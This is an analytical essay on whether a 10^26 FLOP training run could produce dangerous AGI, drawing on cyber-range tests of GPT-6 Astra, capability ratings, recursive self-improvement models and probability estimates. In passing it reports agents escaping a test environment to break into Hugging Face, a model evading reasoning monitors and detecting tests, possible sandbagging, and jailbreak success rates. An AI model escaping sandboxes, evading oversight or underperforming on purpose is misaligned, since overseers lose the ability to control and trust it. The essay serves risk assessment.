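Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish enough information for a good estimate of training compute. Of the open-weight models on Epoch AI's list, Llama 3.1 405B used the most, but more efficient models have since outperformed it with much less. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came close to the performance of the best models in 2025 with at most a twentieth of 10^26 FLOP.

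The best open models are only a few months behind the closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the gap at four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before their release, puts it at four to six months. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that open models will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

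If the leading open models of 2026 also used well under 10^26 FLOP, these lags give a rough lower limit on what a 10^26 run can do. A developer with more compute and the same methods should at least match the open models, and therefore the closed frontier of about half a year earlier. But the real gap between open and closed models may be wider than the measured one, because some developers train heavily for the tests. Some also depend on distilling larger closed models.

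If Astra used 10^27 FLOP, a 10^26 run would need methods ten times as efficient to match it. Reaching that efficiency would take about two years if efficiency triples annually, but only nine to twelve months if it improves 10- to 20-fold a year, which seems typical of catch-up progress. Haigh's forecast for 2027 fits the faster pace, provided the open models that catch up aren't trained with much more than 10^26 FLOP.

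### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI's newest evidence on hacking comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent attacks without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. The defences include encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. AISI did not plant a route in for the agent to find. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

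AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

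GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and $50 of computation, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges.

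The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no human or AI defenders were watching the network. A Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. But the models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

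Haigh says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thinks it is "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

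Zero Energy is much harder than the ranges that challenged models in the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its improvement since the earlier test changed AISI's estimate of the frontier, without a new model release.

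Even the Zero Energy result falls well short of the direct bar. To disrupt key societal functions around the world, an attacker would have to hit a great many organisations, get from office networks to the equipment that runs things like power and water, and keep victims from restoring their systems. Money wouldn't stop such an attacker, since 10,000 attacks at $168 each would cost $1.7 million, but defenders might. Once they saw the first break-ins, they could close the weakness elsewhere, disconnect machines and restore from backups. Zero Energy had no defenders, and Cooling Tower is the only one of these ranges that involves physical equipment.

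### Time horizons beyond the tests

AISI also estimates time horizons for security tasks, as METR does for software. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which is almost threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for an 80% success rate, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). METR's software horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

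The longest horizons are unreliable because the test tasks have become too short. To estimate an 80% horizon, researchers plot success against task length and find where the fitted curve falls to 80%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed almost all of AISI's longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If a model rarely fails, the curve never falls to 80% within the range of the tests, and the horizon depends on an assumption about how the model would perform on longer tasks. METR's horizons have the same weakness once a model completes most of METR's longest tasks.

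Long horizons matter for the direct bar because a worldwide attack would take sustained work, and a model with a horizon of days could handle more of it than one with a horizon of hours. But these tasks have a clear goal and no opponent, so a long horizon on them may not carry over to weeks of conflict with people trying to shut the system down.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could enable. It rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it gave the model that rating. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two unknown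 flaws and used them in an attack, according to Fortune (2026).

The security company Irregular tested Astra independently. Astra's average success rate was 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

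GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, is even better at exploiting known flaws. It ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In Irregular's tests, it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. None of the models broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

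Irregular's results are hard to reconcile with the Critical rating unless "hardened" covers different levels of protection. Zero Energy comes close to the second test in OpenAI's definition, because AISI gave the models a goal but no method and they devised their own. Irregular's hardest targets were evidently tougher than Zero Energy. Either way, a model can qualify for the rating by breaking into systems one at a time, and causing a global catastrophe takes much more than that.

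The lack of progress on evasion is probably the most reassuring of these results. The 52% is an average over challenges, not the chance of escaping notice in a real organisation. But if an attacker had about that chance at each target, and the targets were independent, it would get through ten of them unnoticed about once in 700 tries. Stealth matters less in a fast attack, though, because defenders who take days to respond may notice it too late.

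### Biology and general ability

Tests in biology have shown less recent change than tests in hacking. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its tests included a version without biological safeguards, so refusals shouldn't have hidden the model's capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that they deserve the Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

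Earlier models were already strong in this field. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described systems that outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. These findings mostly concern misuse, where a human still carries out the attack. To meet the direct bar through biology, a system would have to arrange the physical work itself, perhaps by deceiving or hiring people or by controlling laboratory equipment. None of these tests measured whether a system could do so.

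The direct bar also applies only to general systems. At Astra's launch on September 3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on the model as the first AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with special supporting software and 62.7% with the test's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation that runs the test warns that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Still, the 62.7% score makes it hard to argue that such systems simply break down on unfamiliar problems, as Gary Marcus argued of the models of 2025. Astra may still be unable to carry out a long plan in the real world, which the puzzles don't test.

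### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, wasn't involved. The incident shows that systems without Astra's abilities can do real damage that nobody asked for. But a break-in at a technology company is far from a disruption of society, so the incident is stronger evidence that AI systems might attempt something harmful than that they could carry out a catastrophe.

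People have also used AI in larger attacks. In late November, an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services, according to TRT Haber. Separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government and the European Commission. By early December the British government hadn't said who attacked the department, and it's unclear how much of the work AI did. A few days of disruption at one department doesn't approach the direct bar, though similar disruption in dozens of countries at once, lasting for months, would. The attack may also have taken a skilled human team. In November the NCSC expected AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

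### How much the absence of a catastrophe proves

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the size that the direct bar requires. How reassuring that is depends on how likely one would have been by now if existing models were capable of it. Let p be the probability one gave, before looking at the record, that a model clears the direct bar. Let c be the chance that a model able to cause a catastrophe would already have done so. After a clean record, the probability that the model clears the bar is

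p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 10% and c is 90%, a clean record lowers the probability to about 1%. If c is 50%, the probability falls to about 5%, and if c is 10%, it falls only to about 9%.

For models from early 2025, c is fairly high. Grok 3 has been public for almost two years, so people have had plenty of time to misuse it or leave it running unsupervised. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Test results from that time also suggest the models were far from catastrophic ability. The models AISI tested in 2025 succeeded at only about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. Together these are good evidence that neither 10^26 FLOP nor several times as much was enough with the methods of early 2025.

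For the newest models, c is much lower. By early December 2026, GPT-6 Astra had been out for three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities and put tighter default restrictions on GPT-6.2. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user made 20 different attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the real chance should be lower.

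Other safeguards have also had gaps. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the versions with full public safeguards had refused throughout. In 2025 AISI could get around the protections of every system it tested, though finding a general method took several hours instead of minutes. If a model that cleared the direct bar had been publicly available for years behind safeguards like these, somebody would probably have got past them. Over a few months, such safeguards could be enough to prevent misuse.

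Refusals don't protect against a system that acts without a request, as the agents did in July, so OpenAI depends on monitoring for that. It says it monitors everything Astra does in internal use, including its written reasoning, and tests the model's behaviour before allowing that use. But GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A catastrophe also requires a capable system to attempt one, or somebody to direct it to. The absence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that a system is incapable of causing one, because it may only lack the inclination.

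So for Astra, the tests are better evidence than the clean record. Irregular's hardest targets withstood attack, evasion scores stayed at about half, and the models AISI tested faced no live opponents. These results make it unlikely that Astra clears the direct bar, but they are less trustworthy because models can recognise tests, and AISI expects that it has underestimated what the models can do. If Astra took 10^27 FLOP to train, a 10^26 run with the same methods would produce a still weaker model. If it took about 10^26, a run of this size can already produce a model that breaks into a protected company network in a simulation, and better methods would have to close the remaining gap to the direct bar over the next few years.

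## Whether AI doing AI research would cut the requirement faster

Almost all the measured progress in algorithms and data comes from years when people did the research. If AI systems took over that work, the compute requirement could fall much faster, which is why the research bar matters for a run of fixed size. Suppose clearing the direct bar takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and a 10^26 FLOP run produces a system that can do AI research but couldn't cause a catastrophe. If copies of that system made training a hundred times as efficient, a second 10^26 FLOP run would clear the direct bar. If efficiency tripled every year, people would need a little over four years to achieve that gain, while AI researchers might need only months.

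A limit on the size of training runs would do little to prevent this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, and a company could expand those while keeping every final run at 10^26 FLOP.

### Two opposing effects

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask which effect would be stronger once AI systems can do all the research, holding hardware constant. A software intelligence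 explosion is accelerating progress that comes only from AI systems improving algorithms and data.

Their example starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the same chips can run two such researchers. The next doubling is harder, but twice as many researchers are working on it. What happens then depends on how much harder it is:

| AI researchers at work | Papers for the next doubling, if the number triples each time | Months it takes | Papers for the next doubling, if the number rises by half each time | Months it takes |
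| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, progress gradually slows. If each requires only 50% more papers, it takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total stays under eight months however many doublings there are. Taken literally, that means infinite progress within eight months, but physical limits would slow it at some point.

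Eth and Davidson describe the balance with one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles:

A ∝ R^r

Here A is the efficiency of the software and R is all the research done up to that point. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. Twice as many researchers share the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, fades if r is below 1, and stays exponential if r is 1. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

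How fast things go also depends on the starting speed. A company with enough chips to train a frontier model can afterwards use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson guess that AI researchers in such numbers would at first double software efficiency every month or two, compared with about every six months in early 2025. With a first doubling of one month, the formula gives these times:

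| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 100-fold gain | Time to a 100,000-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 8 years | Thousands of years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 months | 33 years |
| 1 | The same | 7 months | 17 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months | 3.4 months |

With an r of 0.7, there would be no explosion, but software would still become a hundred times as efficient in a year and a half. So even if progress fades, the compute requirement could still fall quickly. If the requirement is 10^28 FLOP, whether r is 0.5 or 0.7 matters much more than whether r is 1.4 or 2.

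These times are optimistic in some ways. Eth and Davidson count every improvement that gets more useful work from the same chips, including ways to run a finished model with less compute, and only part of that gain reduces the compute needed for training. The first AI systems able to do all the research may also be very slow. If each copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

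### Estimating r from the past

People do most AI research today, but r describes how hard improvements are to find, whether people or AI systems look for them. Eth and Davidson could therefore estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Their main evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. It estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4.

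Epoch AI's central estimates of r for some other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain on large datasets was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. They advise readers to take that figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

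They then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Training methods, fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model multiply one another's benefits, which might double r. Entirely new capabilities, which the efficiency figures mostly exclude, might double it again. Their best guess for r is then between 1 and 4.

That range applies when hardware keeps growing, as it did in the years the data cover. Counting only researchers credits them with progress that may have come from their growing supply of chips. With hardware constant, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. This lower range includes both fading and explosive progress, and in the table a hundredfold gain takes anywhere from three months to eight years. They still think an explosion is at least "decently likely". These numbers support neither I. J. Good's "unquestionably" nor a confident denial.

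### Too few chips, or too little time

The main reason for the lower range is that AI researchers would need to run experiments, and a million of them sharing the chips that a few thousand people use now might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A developer that can train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute can test ten times as many variants on the same hardware. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on things that need little compute, such as the software around a finished model.

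They also think small experiments might replace many large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI had already chosen GPT-4's design, and it is harder to predict from small models which of two new designs will be better at full size.

The other obstacle Eth and Davidson discuss is the length of training runs. If each generation of AI researchers has to spend months training the next, that limits how fast progress can become. They suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, after a 30-fold gain, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to increase capability. They expect long training runs to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

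Training time is less of a problem than they suggest for a run held at 10^26 FLOP. Such a run takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and would take about three days on a million, if the developer could use that many efficiently. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may take longer. Even so, a company with far more chips than one 10^26 run requires could train several generations in a year.

The shortage of compute for experiments is harder to dismiss, particularly if past progress depended on ever larger runs, as the MIT experiments suggest. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale, and that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would offer no new scales. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to exploit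 it. Progress at a fixed size then eventually stops, however many AI researchers work on it.

The appendix also gives a reason to doubt this extreme. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. If they had expected to stay at 10^26 FLOP permanently, they would have looked for methods that work well at that size, much as university researchers already look for ways to use small budgets. AIs doing research under a hard cap would do the same. Past data can't show how much they would find, because no leading company has worked under such a cap.

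### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all the research. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors examined the present situation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where AI systems help but people still do much of the work. They ask whether better AI now raises research output enough for progress to keep accelerating with no more people or chips. With their estimates, the strength of this loop is

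r × s × 6.5

where s is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its effective compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the inputs to research also roughly tripled. The threshold for s is then 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold it would have had to make the company's research 15% more productive.

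The real figure seems lower. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model released with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56.

A loop weaker than 1 can't keep accelerating by itself, but it still makes progress faster as long as companies keep adding people and chips. If those inputs grow at a steady rate, a loop strength of 0.56 eventually makes efficiency grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without the loop.

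Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation "very rough", and the result depends heavily on the inputs. Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year instead of threefold, which would raise r to about 2.1. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. If the true gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the loop is half as strong.

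| Algorithmic progress | Loop strength if AI doubled productivity | Loop strength if AI quadrupled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of fast algorithmic progress and the staff's own estimate puts the loop above 1. But the loop may strengthen. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the value of the latest point on the index. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the agents have become much more useful, but it also means OpenAI is using more effort to get whatever progress it makes, which lowers r.

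### What agents still do badly

Experiments with agents show how such a loop could stall. Cunningham and other METR researchers had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' work costs about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, seemingly because they had run out of easy ideas.

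Agents may also make only part of a training run more efficient. Suppose two processes each account for half of the run's computation, and agents make one of them a hundred times as efficient. The run becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still needs as much computation as before. Agents will probably do best on components where a quick test shows whether a change helped. New architectures are harder to test, and one of them, the transformer, produced the biggest gain of the past decade.

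Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms without improving much at anything else. A 10^26 FLOP model that cleared the research bar might then produce a successor that was superb at AI research but still couldn't plan a campaign against real-world defenders. This would weaken the link between the two bars, though perhaps only temporarily, since such a successor could discover a way for models to learn efficiently in new situations.

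Standard tests give only limited help in judging this. In one of them, CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But reproducing a result takes much less judgement than deciding what to study. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such tests may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. Better evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

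### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all of them self-reported. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

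Anthropic worked out these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic admits that companies have no standard method for this and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

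However, even if AI does most of the work, the rest limits how much faster research can go. If AI made 80% of the work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only 3.6 times as fast. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already run into this problem, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The remaining work may also depend more on judgement. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

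OpenAI makes similar claims. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says that by its own measurements it has built an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

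The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers had extensive access to the company. They estimate that capabilities there are advancing roughly twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. These figures appear in thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

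In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave only a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

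Public data shows steadier progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. The two findings may be compatible, because companies have stronger models in-house than on the market, and thezvi says the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. Anthropic could also have sped up without raising the best score at first, if it was catching up with a rival.

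Doubling the pace would matter a great deal for a 10^26 FLOP run. If the old pace was about 14 points a year, the new one adds another 14. If AI research accounts for half of that increase, or 7 points, and each factor of e in efficiency is worth 6.5 points, the yearly efficiency gain is multiplied by about 2.9, rising from threefold to roughly ninefold. The ends of METR's interval give yearly gains of about 4-fold and 26-fold. At ninefold, a requirement of 10^28 FLOP would fall to 10^26 in a little over two years instead of four.

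That conversion is generous because it assumes that higher index scores reflect better methods that would also work in a 10^26 FLOP run, but Anthropic may have found some of those methods only by training larger models. It also assumes that the index tracks the skills dangerous AGI needs. Still, if METR is even roughly right, the rates measured up to 2025 are too low for forecasts that start from late 2026.

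None of this shows that an explosion has begun. A loop of strength 0.56, which doesn't sustain itself, would eventually produce about a doubling. The same doubling could also be an early stage of something faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out. It also says that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases for information about how far AI research has been automated.

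### How efficient could software become?

Even a very fast explosion would end as software approached the best that the hardware allows, because r would fall towards zero. Nobody knows where that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason for it to lie just above human ability, since humans are just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. They also expect developers to train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain has performed by adulthood.

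On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. If a 10^26 FLOP run produced a system about as good at research as a person, we would know from the brain that a hundredfold gain in efficiency is physically possible. With that gain, a second run of the same size would match a 10^28 FLOP run that used the first run's algorithms. If the first AI researcher took 10^28 FLOP to train, there would be room for a gain of at least 10,000-fold. The brain's efficiency isn't an upper limit, because evolution had to build the brain from living cells and keep its energy use low.

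A ceiling on software efficiency matters most if the requirement is very high. Barnett's central estimate of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms comes to about 10^31 in 2025, if efficiency tripled each year. If software could never become more than 10^5 times as efficient as it was in 2025, to pick an arbitrary ceiling, that requirement would reach 10^26 only at the ceiling. Davidson's 10^36 with 2020 algorithms comes to about 4 × 10^33 in 2025, so it would never fall below 4 × 10^28. On his figures, no amount of automated research would make 10^26 FLOP enough for AI to do all human cognitive work, though it might still be enough for dangerous AGI, which is a lower bar. If the 2025 requirement was 10^28, software would need to become only 100 times as efficient, a thousandth of what the ceiling allows.

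A single ceiling is also a simplification. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI automation might spread, uses one number for algorithmic progress across all training runs. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation because improvements may differ with the scale of computation. The most efficient possible method for a 10^28 FLOP run might be of little use at 10^26, in which case algorithmic progress for the smaller run would reach its limit earlier.

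## Turning the estimates into probabilities

A probability distribution for the compute requirement and a rate of algorithmic progress together give the chance that a 10^26 FLOP run is enough in a given year. Epoch AI built its interactive forecast in much the same way, but it also included investment and chip prices, which don't matter here because the size of the run is fixed. Nobody knows the compute requirement or the rate of progress well, so the calculation here is illustrative and most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

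### A worked example

Matthew Barnett estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by lowering the result of the direct approach. His estimate has a median of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. To turn this into probabilities, we can assume that the logarithm of the requirement follows a normal distribution. That gives a 16% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, which is close to the "perhaps 15%" Barnett gave separately.

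The chance that a 10^26 FLOP run is enough t years after 2023 is then

P(t) = Φ((26 + gt − 32) / 3)

where g is the number of orders of magnitude by which efficiency improves each year, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, g is 1. A 10^26 run in 2026 then has the effective compute of a 10^29 run in 2023, which is one standard deviation below the median, and the chance is 16%.

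If no 10^26 run has been enough by 2026, the chance that one is enough by 2029 is

(P(6) − P(3)) / (1 − P(3))

| Efficiency gain per year | Enough in 2023 | Enough by 2026 | Enough by 2029 | By 2029, if not by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57-fold | 2% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| 3-fold | 2% | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2% | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| 60-fold | 2% | 41% | 94% | 90% |

The lowest rate comes from small experiments at a fixed run size, and the highest is an estimate of catch-up progress. Threefold and tenfold a year are more plausible rates for new capabilities. Progress at 60-fold a year would also soon reach any limit on software efficiency. If that limit is 100,000 times the efficiency of 2025, progress stops before the end of 2027, and the 90% probability falls to about two thirds. At tenfold a year or less, the same limit makes no difference before 2029.

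### Which assumptions matter most

A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* thought Barnett's distribution was far too high because it seemed to assume that developers would train AI mainly by having it imitate people, which is inefficient. The commenter thought a reasonable central guess was about 10^29 FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. Barnett replied that he was counting effective compute, and that by this measure GPT-4 might be three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, so 10^32 FLOP was only a little over two more jumps of that size.

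If the median is 10^29 and the spread stays the same, the chance in 2023 rises from 2% to 16%. The chance for the three years after 2026 rises to 26% at threefold progress, 68% at tenfold and 98% at 60-fold.

In 2023 the result depends entirely on the median and the spread. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more each year because its effect accumulates. By 2029, the difference between threefold and tenfold annual progress adds up to 3.1 orders of magnitude, about as much as the difference between the two medians. For 2026 to 2029 alone, the rate matters more than the median. Going from threefold to tenfold raises the chance from 9% to 41%, while lowering the median to 10^29 raises it only to 26%.

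A narrower spread can also lower or raise the probability. Halving Barnett's standard deviation from three orders of magnitude to 1.5 would lower the 9% to 2% and raise the 41% to 49%.

All these figures leave out the larger runs that companies have already completed. If the growth trend held after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that run wasn't enough for dangerous AGI either, the probabilities fall. At threefold progress a year, efficiency improves 27-fold in three years, so a 10^26 FLOP run in 2029 would have barely more effective compute than the mid-2026 run, and the probability drops from 9% to less than 1%. At tenfold progress it drops from 41% to 29%, and at 60-fold from 90% to 85%.

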